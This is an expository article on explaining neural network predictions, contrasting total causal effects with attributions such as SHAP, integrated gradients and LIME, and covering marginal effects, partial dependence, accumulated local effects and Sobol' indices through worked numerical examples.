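# Total effects of inputs in neural network predictors, and exact versus approximate attributions

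## What a total effect is and how it differs from an attribution

The total effect of an input on a machine-learning prediction is how much the prediction changes when someone changes that input in the world and the things that depend on it change as a result. An attribution is the share of one particular prediction that is credited to an input. A loan applicant with a low credit score might want an attribution to learn which of their details lowered the score, or a total effect to learn how the score would change if they earned more. The best-known methods for explaining neural networks (SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME) produce attributions, but people often read them as total effects.

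A neural network is a function made of many simple numerical steps, with weights that a training procedure tunes on past cases. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a function $f$ that takes a list of inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a number $f(x)$, such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. A trained network used this way is called a neural predictor. Anyone who can run $f$ can change one input, run $f$ again and compare the two outputs.

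A toy credit score is enough to show where effects and attributions part:

$$f(\text{income}, \text{savings}) = 2\cdot\text{income} + 4\cdot\text{savings}$$

Both inputs are scaled so that the average applicant has 0. In the population, savings rise by 0.5 for each extra unit of income, because people who earn more save some of the extra. Real networks are more complex than this, but linear functions are the easiest case for attributions, so a gap between the attribution and the total effect here can't come from complexity inside the network.

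### Setting an input and observing it

Intervening on an input means setting it to a value from outside, while observing it means finding out that it has that value. The difference matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose income has variance 1 and the part of savings unrelated to income has variance 0.25, both normally distributed. Applicants whose savings are one unit above average then also have, on average, an income one unit above average, and they score 6 points above the average applicant. Giving an average applicant one more unit of savings leaves income unchanged and raises the score by only 4 points. The other 2 points come from the higher income that tends to accompany higher savings but isn't caused by them.

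Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, base their account of attributions on this distinction and add another, between the features of a real person and the numbers entered into the algorithm. A bank clerk can enter a higher income into $f$ without changing the savings entry, even though a real person's raise might also change their savings. They also note that the output of $f$ is the output of a system, not a property of the outside world. Changing an input can therefore change a credit score without changing whether the applicant repays.

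### Model-only effects and total causal effects

The model-only effect of an input is the change in the prediction when that one entry moves by some amount $\delta$ and all the other entries, written $x_{-i}$, stay the same:

$$f(x_i + \delta,\; x_{-i}) - f(x)$$

In the credit score example, a raise of 1 changes the prediction by +2 for everybody. Dividing the change in the prediction by $\delta$ and letting $\delta$ shrink toward zero gives the gradient. The gradient is one kind of marginal effect, which is the change in the prediction per small or stated change in an input. Analysts also summarise such changes over many cases, for instance in partial dependence curves and Sobol' indices.

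The total causal effect lets the other inputs respond. Write $\tilde{x}_{-i}$ for the values that they take once the change in input $i$ has worked its way through:

$$f(x_i + \delta,\; \tilde{x}_{-i}) - f(x)$$

Raising income by 1 raises savings by 0.5, so the score rises by 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4. Calculating this number requires knowing how savings respond to income, which is a fact about people that can't be learned by running $f$. It has to come from experiments, or from assumptions that researchers usually write down as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

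The total causal effect splits into a direct effect, which runs straight from the input to the prediction, and an indirect effect, which runs through other inputs:

$$\underbrace{f(x_i + \delta, x_{-i}) - f(x)}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{f(x_i + \delta, \tilde{x}_{-i}) - f(x_i + \delta, x_{-i})}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The direct part is the model-only effect again. For the raise, the split is 2 + 2.

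This way of splitting an effect comes from epidemiology. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland asked in 1992 what fraction of the total effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks does not go through high blood pressure. Their "pure direct effect" is the effect of quitting when blood pressure is held at the value it would have had without quitting. The rest of the total effect is the "total indirect effect". In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), Pearl calls the same direct effect "natural" and contrasts it with a "controlled" direct effect, for which the analyst chooses the value of the intermediate variable.

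In linear systems like the credit score, the two kinds of direct effect agree, but in other systems they can differ completely. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If we instead fix aspirin at some positive dose, the controlled direct effect is the drug's whole benefit. If aspirin alone also does nothing for this patient, the recovery is an interaction, a part of the result that depends on two causes jointly and can't be divided into one piece for each. The formula above counts interactions as part of the indirect effect by convention, and other conventions would be just as consistent.

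An input can also have a total causal effect on a prediction without appearing in the calculation. If income is removed from the credit score, leaving 4 × savings, changing the income entry does nothing, but a raise of 1 still lifts the score by 2 through savings. This is one reason "irrelevant" is ambiguous when applied to an input. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines irrelevance separately for the function itself, statistical association with the outcome, predictive accuracy and causal intervention, then gives conditions under which the definitions coincide and counterexamples where they do not. Its causal definition concerns the real outcome, such as repayment, rather than the prediction.

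### Attributions and their formulas

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of contributions, one per input, to the prediction at $x$ relative to a baseline input. The baseline, or reference, can be a single point, such as a black image or the average applicant, or a set of cases. An attribution needs a reference because "income lowered this score" makes sense only in comparison with some other income.

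Changing the reference value changes both the attributions and the question they answer. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on simulated data in which one input had a mean of 2 and added to the outcome one for one. That input's average contribution is theoretically 2 when measured from zero and 0 when measured from its own mean, and both values are correct.

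Many attribution methods aim for completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the reference:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(\text{reference})$$

When the reference is a set of cases, the last term is the average prediction over the set. Completeness makes attributions a full account of the prediction only in the sense that they add up to the right total. It does not determine how much of that total goes to each input.

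**SHAP.** The SHAP value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into the method that now carries the name. The inputs are the players. A coalition $S$ is a subset of inputs that keep their actual values while reference values replace the rest, and its worth $v(S)$ is the average prediction under that replacement. The SHAP value of input $i$ is

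$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $x_S$ contains the actual values of the inputs in the coalition $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ contains values drawn from the reference cases for the inputs outside it. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the inputs. So the SHAP value measures how much the expected prediction changes when input $i$ switches from reference values to its actual value, averaged over all possible orders of switching the inputs.

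An applicant with income −1 and savings −0.5 has a score of −4. With the whole population as the reference, the empty coalition is worth 0, income alone −2, savings alone −2, and both together −4. Income adds −2 whether it enters first or second, so its SHAP value is −2. For linear functions with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut. The SHAP value is the input's weight times its distance from the mean, which here is 2 × (−1 − 0) = −2.

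**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues start from a single reference point $x'$ and walk in a straight line to $x$, adding up the gradient on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This measures how much of the difference between $f(x')$ and $f(x)$ accumulates through input $i$ when all the inputs move together at a steady pace. For the same applicant and a reference of (0, 0), the gradient for income is 2 everywhere on the line, and income again gets −2.

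Integrated gradients and the Shapley rule can disagree on nonlinear functions. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3), with a reference of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller input along the entire line between the two points. The Shapley rule gives each input one half, because the minimum stays at zero unless both inputs increase. Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. The choice is less subjective for someone asking about effects. A small change in $x_2$ at (1, 3) does not change the prediction, so its Shapley credit of one half can't be a guide to the effect of changing it.

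**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a prediction with a small stand-in model $g$ that imitates $f$ near the case. LIME makes perturbed copies of the case by dropping parts of it at random (words from a text, patches from an image), runs $f$ on each copy $z$, gives nearby copies more weight, and picks the stand-in that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

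where $z'$ records which parts are present, $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how far "near" extends, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of parts with a non-zero weight. In the main version $g$ is linear, and its weights measure how strongly the presence of each part goes with a higher output among the nearby copies. If the network curves sharply even close to the case, Ribeiro and colleagues warn, there may be no faithful linear stand-in to find.

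How a LIME weight relates to the credit score depends on how LIME is set up. If "absent" means "replaced by the average" and the penalty is left out, the weight for income is −2, the same as the SHAP value. If the line is fitted to the raw income values instead, the weight is +2, which is the model-only effect of one unit of income.

### Two applicants, one raise

Here is the applicant from above next to an average one, both considering a raise of 1.

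| Applicant | Score | Effect of the raise, savings fixed | Effect of the raise, savings follow | SHAP value of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income −1, savings −0.5 | −4 | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| Income 0, savings 0 | 0 | +2 | +4 | 0 |

The SHAP value of −2 is correct. This applicant's income makes the score 2 points lower than an average income would. Since $f$ is linear, −2 is also the model-only effect of lowering income from the average to −1 with savings fixed. The raise happens to do the reverse, moving income from −1 to the average, so the first row shows +2.

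The coincidence disappears in the second row, where the applicant has an average income. Income gets a SHAP value of 0 because it explains none of the difference between this applicant and the average. A reader who takes that 0 to mean "income doesn't matter to my score" will be wrong, since a raise can still add 4 points. For an applicant with income −3, the SHAP value is −6, while the two effects are still +2 and +4. For a linear function, the applicant's current income changes the attribution but not the effects.

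In this example, dividing the attribution, −2, by the distance from the mean, −1, recovers the model-only effect, 2. The division fails at the mean, where the distance is zero. For a curved function, it gives the average slope between the reference and the case, which may be very different from the slope from the case onwards.

### Four ways an explanation can miss the effect

A reader can get the wrong effect from an explanation because the explanation defines the effect differently from what the reader intends, ignores dependence between inputs, or contains computation error, or because the reader misreads it. Exact computation removes only the computation error.

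A difference of definition is a gap between an exactly computed attribution and the effect in question. Every gap in the "savings fixed" column of the table above is of this kind. The gap grows with curvature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which climbs steeply and then levels off. For the prediction at $x = 1$ against a reference of 0, integrated gradients gives the only input a score of about 0.993. This is the whole difference in the prediction, so completeness holds exactly. Raising $x$ by another unit adds only about 0.007. Sarpong and Commey use the function to show that the gradient at $x = 1$, about 0.034, misses how much the input has contributed. The function also shows that an input can have a large, exactly computed contribution even when raising it further would barely change the prediction.

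The gap between +2 and +4 comes from ignoring the dependence between inputs. The same error can occur without attributions, because an effect computed from the model alone also ignores this dependence. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe an applicant with a salary of \$75,000 and \$25,000 in the bank, facing a predictor that grants the loan when salary plus five times the balance reaches \$225,000. If only one input changes, the applicant needs a salary of \$100,000 or a balance of \$30,000. But if people in this world save 30 percent of their salary, a raise to \$85,000 brings \$3,000 in extra savings, and the total rises by the required 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = \$25,000. Advice that holds the balance fixed therefore asks for a raise 2.5 times as large as needed. In their other example, moving a rice paddy uphill also cools it, so a change of altitude that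 looks good with temperature held fixed may not change the predicted yield.

Several researchers have tried to build dependence into the attribution by changing how the missing inputs get their values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, which here means averaging over the savings of people with this applicant's income when only income is known. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) treats the known inputs as set by intervention rather than observed, so setting income affects savings, but not the reverse. It also considers a variant in which causes always enter before their effects. All of these attributions have exact values for the applicant with income −1 and savings −0.5.

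| How the missing inputs get their values | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| From the population, ignoring the known inputs (marginal) | −2 | −2 |
| From people who share the known inputs (conditional) | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| From the response to setting the known inputs (causal) | −3 | −1 |
| The same, with income always entering first | −4 | 0 |

Every row adds up to −4. The last row reflects the total causal effect of the raise, which is an improvement for a reader who cares about root causes. Yet all four rules give the average applicant 0 for income, even though a raise is still worth 4 points. Dependence between inputs is therefore a separate problem from the difference in definition between attributions and total effects.

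Researchers disagree about which row deserves the name. Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule with a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, applied to data in which the two are always equal. The conditional rule credits the ignored input with plus or minus one quarter, while the marginal rule gives it zero. Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values contain only direct effects. In their bike rental example, the marginal rule gives the same explanation for two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter, though that temperature is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Much of the disagreement arises because Janzing and colleagues are asking about the algorithm, while Heskes and colleagues are asking about the world. The conditional rule is the hardest to defend as an answer to either question, because it assigns credit based on correlations regardless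 of the direction of causation.

Computation error is the gap between an estimate and the exact value of the same attribution. The SHAP formula runs over every coalition, and 20 inputs already have more than a million coalitions, so software samples them. Software also approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a finite number of steps and fits LIME's line to a finite number of copies. Computing exact SHAP values for neural networks is intractable in general, but *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that encloses the exact value between a lower and an upper bound and tightens them until they meet. If a sampler gives the applicant's income an attribution of −1.7, an exact method corrects it to −2, but this correction does not give the applicant the effect of the raise, which is +4.

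Whether a discrepancy is a computation error or a difference of definition depends on the stated target. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, compared what each tool is supposed to compute with what its algorithm approximates. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose sampler from Lundberg and Lee's paper, is meant to compute the conditional value but in practice estimates a marginal one. In the credit example it would converge to −2, while the conditional definition gives −2.5, and more samples would not close the gap. Boetius and colleagues avoid the mismatch by defining the SHAP value with the marginal rule, which they call standard. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) is more critical. It constructs predictors whose exact SHAP scores mislead about which inputs matter, so a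 better estimator would only approximate the misleading scores more closely. It adds that the approximation in the SHAP software "only makes matters worse".

An attribution can be calculated correctly and still be misread as a rate of change. Sarpong and Commey list claims that they say have appeared in published applied papers, including that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. For the applicant with income −1, this would mean that raising income by one unit would lower the score by 2.

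The best evidence that people misread even exact explanations comes from *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), which used no estimated attributions. The study gave 200 people faithful explanations of two transparent models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and one about something it left unspecified. Feature importance and pictures of the decision surface were among the easiest explanations to understand, but people also drew unsupported conclusions from them most readily. Participants who drew such conclusions were overconfident in them. The results show that readers can infer too much from an explanation that is accurate and easy to understand. The study did not test SHAP values of neural networks, so how often people misread those remains unmeasured here.

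## Measuring effects by changing inputs and rerunning the model

A model-only effect for one case can be computed exactly by running the neural predictor twice, once before the change and once after. Average marginal effects, partial dependence curves and Sobol' indices all come from repeating that comparison over many cases and averaging. Averaging introduces sampling error, and correlated inputs start to cause problems at this step.

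### One case and one change

The model-only effect of raising input $j$ by $h$, $f(x_j + h,\; x_{-j}) - f(x)$, is also called a forward difference. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues call it the forward marginal effect in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022). In an example using one row of the Boston housing data, they raise the average number of rooms per dwelling from 6.54 to 7.54 and leave the other twelve inputs unchanged. The effect is the change in the predicted house value.

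Econometricians more often use the derivative, as Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) note in *fmeffects*, a paper that presents software for forward marginal effects. For a neural network the derivative is exact too, and backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, computes it for all inputs in a single backward pass. But a derivative describes the effect of a vanishingly small change in an input, and people usually want to know the effect of a change of some definite size.

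A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to make the two disagree:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - 3\max(0, x - 1)$$

This function climbs with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and then falls with slope −2. At $x = 0.5$ the derivative is +1.

| Increase in $x$ from 0.5 | Change suggested by the derivative | Forward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | −0.5 |

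Someone who reads the derivative as "one more unit adds one point" gets the wrong sign. The derivative is even more misleading for stepped functions. Suppose a lender approves (1) or refuses (0) applicants based on a credit score cutoff at 600. The derivative of the decision is zero everywhere except at the cutoff, where it doesn't exist, yet an applicant at 595 who gains 10 points goes from refusal to approval. Löwe and colleagues raise the same problem for decision trees, whose predictions are constant between splits.

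Scholbeck and colleagues conclude that analysts should use forward differences instead of derivatives. That seems right for questions about a definite change, but too strong as a general rule. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so forward differences for all of them take 3,073 runs, while one backward pass gives all the derivatives. Forward differences also depend on the size of the step. Löwe and colleagues suggest a natural unit, such as a kilogram of body weight, or one standard deviation if there is no obvious unit. A large step can produce inputs unlike most of the training data, for which the network's output is unreliable. Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge that switching from derivatives to forward differences makes this problem worse.

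A forward difference also carries no information about what happens between its two endpoints. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore pair it with a non-linearity measure. Let $\gamma(t)$ move in a straight line from the original case at $t = 0$ to the changed case at $t = 1$. Let $g(t)$ be the straight line between the two predictions, and $\bar f$ the average prediction along the way. Then

$$\text{NLM} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(f(\gamma(t)) - g(t)\bigr)^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 \bigl(f(\gamma(t)) - \bar f\bigr)^2\,dt}$$

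A value of 1 means the prediction changes at a constant rate along the step, so half the step gives half the effect. At 0, the straight line describes the predictions no better than their average does, and below 0 it describes them worse. In the two-unit network, the step from 0.5 to 1 has a measure of 1, and the step from 0.5 to 1.5 has a measure of about −1.8. The effect of the longer step is still exactly −0.5, but that value is useless for estimating the effect of a shorter step. The integrals usually need numerical approximation, so computing the non-linearity measure takes more model runs than computing the effect.

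### Averages over cases

The average marginal effect is the mean of the forward differences over $n$ cases, each starting from its own values:

$$\text{AME}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[f\bigl(x^{(i)}_j + h,\; x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr) - f\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

For categorical inputs, the analyst swaps one category for another. Löwe and colleagues do this with bike rentals in Washington, D.C., switching the weather from dry to rainy. They average only over the days that were dry, because a day that was already rainy would contribute an effect of zero.

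An average can hide almost everything when inputs interact. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1x_2$$

with independent inputs that have mean 0 and variance 1. Raising $x_1$ by $h$ changes the prediction by $h(1 + x_2)$, which averages to $h$. Raising $x_2$ by $h$ changes it by $h x_1$, which averages to 0. A report of average marginal effects would list $x_2$ as having no effect, even though changing it moves the prediction for every case where $x_1$ isn't exactly zero. Evaluating the effect at the average case instead, another common summary, also gives 0.

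Scholbeck and colleagues propose regional averages for this reason. They calculate the forward difference for every case, use a decision tree to group cases with similar effects, and report one average per group. For $x_2$ in this example, the natural first split is between negative and positive $x_1$. If the inputs are normally distributed, the two groups have average effects of about $-0.8h$ and $+0.8h$. Löwe and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can produce a different tree, so the groups are less dependable than the effects within them.

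### Curves

An individual conditional expectation curve shows the prediction for one case as one input takes each value $z$ in a range and the others stay fixed. Partial dependence is the average of these curves over the cases:

$$\text{ICE}^{(i)}_j(z) = f\bigl(z,\; x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr), \qquad \text{PD}_j(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(z,\; x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

A forward difference is the vertical distance between two points on an individual curve. The average marginal effect generally differs from the distance between two points on the partial dependence curve, because it moves each case from its own value of the input, while partial dependence moves every case from the same starting value. Löwe and colleagues point out that the two match when $f$ is linear in that input.

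For $x_2$ in the example above, the individual curves are straight lines with slope $x_1$, some rising and some falling, and their average, the partial dependence curve, is flat. Plotting the individual curves underneath the average is the easiest way to notice this kind of interaction.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ and the two inputs are always equal in the data, with mean 0. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is $x_1$ times the average of $x_2$, so it is zero everywhere. To compute it, the analyst runs $f$ on combinations such as (1, −1), which never occur in the data. A trained network's outputs for such combinations can be almost anything, because it had no data there to learn from, and they count as much in the average as its outputs for combinations that do occur.

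Accumulated local effects, which Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu introduced in 2020, avoid most of these impossible combinations. The analyst cuts the range of input $j$ into narrow bins. For each case in a bin, the analyst moves the input from the bin's lower edge to its upper edge, keeps the other inputs at that case's own values, and records the change in the prediction. Averaging the changes within each bin and adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve. With very narrow bins, up to a constant, this is

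$$\text{ALE}_j(z) = \int_{z_{\min}}^{z} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j}\,\Big|\, X_j = s\right] ds$$

In the example with equal inputs, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $s$ when $x_1 = s$. The curve is therefore the parabola $x_1^2/2$. The curve for $x_2$ has the same shape, and the two add up to $x_1x_2$ wherever there are data.

Averaging the predictions for the real cases at each value of $x_1$ gives $x_1^2$, which also includes the part of the effect that comes through $x_2$. Accumulated local effects use the same local cases but leave that part out by averaging differences in predictions instead of the predictions themselves. The choice of bins is somewhat arbitrary, since narrow bins contain few cases and wide ones bring back the unrealistic combinations. Partial dependence can be interpreted causally under certain conditions on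 how the inputs influence one another.

### Sobol' indices

Sobol' indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol' developed, measure how much of the variance of the predictions comes from each input. The first-order index covers what an input contributes by itself, and the total index adds every interaction that involves it:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}, \qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}$$

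$S_i$ is the share of output variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the value of input $i$. $S_{T_i}$ is the share that would remain, on average, if we knew all the other inputs.

When inputs are independent, any function with finite variance splits uniquely into a constant, one piece per input, one piece per pair and so on, and the variances of the pieces add up to the whole. For $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$ the constant is 0, the piece for $x_1$ is $x_1$, the piece for $x_2$ is 0 and the joint piece is $x_1x_2$. The two non-zero pieces each have variance 1, which makes 2 in total. Therefore

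$$S_1 = \tfrac12, \quad S_2 = 0, \quad S_{T_1} = 1, \quad S_{T_2} = \tfrac12$$

The total index detects the influence of $x_2$ that the average marginal effect missed, but it can't show the direction because it averages squares. The total indices add up to 1.5 because both include the interaction. Shapley effects, which *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares with Sobol' indices, divide the interaction evenly and give ¾ and ¼.

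The total index is easy to confuse with a total causal effect. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) even describes it as covering "both direct and indirect effects", where "indirect" refers to interactions between inputs inside the function. The index does not measure effects that occur because one input changes another, as when a raise leads to higher savings.

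A literal calculation of the indices needs one loop of runs inside another, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes as potentially too heavy for large networks. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance!*, use a cheaper procedure by the statistician Michiel Jansen:

1. Draw two independent tables of random inputs, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows and $d$ columns.
2. For each input $i$, make a copy of $A$ and replace its column $i$ with column $i$ of $B$. Call the copy $C^{(i)}$.
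3. Run $f$ on every row of $A$, $B$ and the $d$ copies, which takes $N(d + 2)$ runs.
4. Estimate the variance $\hat V$ from the runs on $A$, and calculate

$$\hat S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(f(B_k) - f(C^{(i)}_k)\bigr)^2, \qquad \hat S_{T_i} = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(f(A_k) - f(C^{(i)}_k)\bigr)^2$$

Rows $A_k$ and $C^{(i)}_k$ differ only in input $i$, so the total index is an average of squared forward differences with random steps, halved and divided by the variance. In the example, the difference for $x_2$ is $a_1(a_2 - b_2)$, where $a$ and $b$ are entries of $A$ and $B$. Its square averages to 1 × 2 = 2. Halving this and dividing by the variance of 2 gives the correct index, ½.

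With 20 inputs and $N$ = 1,000, the procedure takes 22,000 runs. Fel and colleagues draw the tables from sequences that cover the space more evenly than random numbers, which makes the estimates converge faster. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) uses the same approach to estimate the indices of a neural network classifier. The estimators require running the model at arbitrary inputs. According to *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024), they also require the distribution of the inputs, including how each input varies given the others. For a neural predictor, that distribution has to be estimated from data on the population.

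### When the inputs are correlated

Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, explain that when inputs are correlated, both indices can still be read as reductions in variance, but the pieces no longer add up to the total variance. The analyst also has to choose how to draw the replacement value for an input. Drawing it from cases that share the other inputs keeps the combinations realistic, but the index can then be zero for an input that the function uses. Drawing it independently gives a variant of the index that is zero only when the function ignores the input, but this produces unrealistic combinations.

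The credit score from before, 2 × income + 4 × savings, shows how far apart these numbers can be. Its variance across the population is 20.

| Share of the variance of the score | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Total index, replacement drawn given the other input | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Variant, replacement drawn independently | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The first-order indices are several times larger than the total ones, which is impossible with independent inputs. Knowing someone's income removes most of the uncertainty about the score, because income also predicts savings. But once we know their savings, learning their income removes little more.

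*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) considers the extreme case of two inputs that are always equal. Knowing one removes all uncertainty about the other, so both total indices are zero whatever the inputs' coefficients. The paper also proves that, under squared error, two popular importance measures estimate the total index before it is divided by the variance. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) drops an input and refits the model, while conditional permutation importance resamples the input given the rest. Both can therefore assign no importance to an input that the function depends on heavily.

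Their alternative first converts the inputs $X$ into independent hidden inputs $Z$, using a smoothed form of optimal transport, a technique for matching one distribution to another while moving values as little as possible. It then calculates the variance that each hidden input accounts for, interactions included, and passes this back to the original inputs:

$$\phi_{X_l} = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\!\left[\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\eta(Z)\mid Z_{-j}\bigr)\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[X_l \mid Z]}{\partial Z_j}\right)^{\!2}\right]$$

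Here $\eta(Z)$ is the expected outcome given the hidden inputs, and the squared derivative measures how strongly input $l$ responds to hidden input $j$. For linear functions of standardised, normally distributed inputs, the unsmoothed version reduces to a classical method for dividing explained variance among correlated inputs. For the credit score, it assigns 45 percent to income and 55 percent to savings.

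The result depends on the choice of hidden inputs. In their example with two identical inputs, Du and colleagues use the shared value as a hidden input, so each original input receives the whole variance instead of the half it would get under the classical division. They accept that results depend on such choices and treat the transport settings as part of the definition.

In one of their simulations, the outcome is $5X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ has no effect on it but is correlated with $X_1$. As the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the theoretical LOCO value for $X_1$ falls from 24 to 9. At a correlation of 0.8, the new measure still gave $X_1$ at least 16, but it also gave $X_2$ a positive value. The linear formula puts the two values at 17 and 8, so about a third of the importance goes to an input whose forward difference is zero for every case. Du and colleagues intend this because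 they want to credit inputs that carry a predictive signal through correlation, but it makes the measure unsuitable for finding out what changing $X_2$ would do. The simulations also used random forests to estimate the true relationship in the data, so they don't test how well the measure describes a particular neural network.

### Applications to neural networks

Hahn and colleagues estimated total indices for networks by swapping one input value at a time between randomly chosen cases. They were mainly interested in the sum of the indices, called the mean dimension. This is the average number of inputs per piece of the function, with each piece weighted by its variance, and it equals 1 when the inputs do not interact.

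They first trained a network on 48,000 evaluations of the Ishigami function, a standard test function with three inputs and a known mean dimension of 1.24. The estimate from the network was 1.241. They then turned to Level E, a simulator with 12 uncertain inputs that computes the radiation dose people would receive from buried nuclear waste. The network reproduced the simulator closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.974. Stream flow had a total index of 0.66 and water velocity in the first rock layer had one of 0.63, in line with earlier studies of the simulator. These conditions are favourable because the inputs are independent and the simulator generates the outcome from them alone, so changing an input in the network imitates changing it in the simulated world.

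Photographs are harder because neighbouring pixels are correlated. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, Hahn and colleagues used the independent variant to map pixel importance, and found that the centre of the image mattered most and the borders least. To estimate the mean dimension, they added a layer in front of each trained network to vary uncorrelated combinations of pixels instead of single pixels. The estimates were 2.97 for LeNet-5, a small network, 5.55 for DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101. As they acknowledge, uncorrelated combinations can still be dependent, so these figures are better for comparing networks than as exact counts of interacting inputs.

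To avoid the correlation between pixels, Fel and colleagues divide a single image into an 11 × 11 grid and fade each of the 121 regions towards black by an independent random amount. The total index of a region measures how much of the variation in the network's output comes from fading it. With $N$ = 32, an explanation takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs. The drawback is that half-faded images look unlike the photographs on which the network was trained.

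To test the maps, they removed the highest-ranked pixels first and recorded how quickly the network's score fell, where a lower number means a faster fall. On ResNet50V2 their method got 0.121, against 0.123 for integrated gradients and 0.127 for RISE, an earlier method that also uses random masks. Integrated gradients did better on the other three networks. This test shows how useful the ranking of regions is, but it doesn't check whether the indices are the right size.

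Their experiment with text shows more clearly that a Sobol' index depends on the distribution of inputs. They explained the predictions of BERT, a language model, on film reviews by removing random sets of words. Leaving out one word at a time worked better, scoring 0.531 against 0.662 for the total index (lower is better). Fel and colleagues attributed the gap to their masks, which removed half the words on average. When they removed far fewer words, the total index's score improved to 0.527. The network was the same, and drawing more samples from the original distribution would not have produced this improvement.

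### Closed-form indices

For some networks, formulas replace the sampling. Darges, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2022), in *Extreme learning machines for variance-based global sensitivity analysis*, use a network with one hidden layer, random hidden weights and an exponential activation function:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j}\beta_j e^{b_j}\prod_{l=1}^{d}e^{w_{jl}x_l}$$

Each factor depends on a single input. If that input is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of $e^{wx}$ is $(e^{w} - 1)/w$, so the mean, the variance and both kinds of index can be computed from the weights. Darges and colleagues say that the activation functions common in machine learning make the same calculation impractical or impossible.

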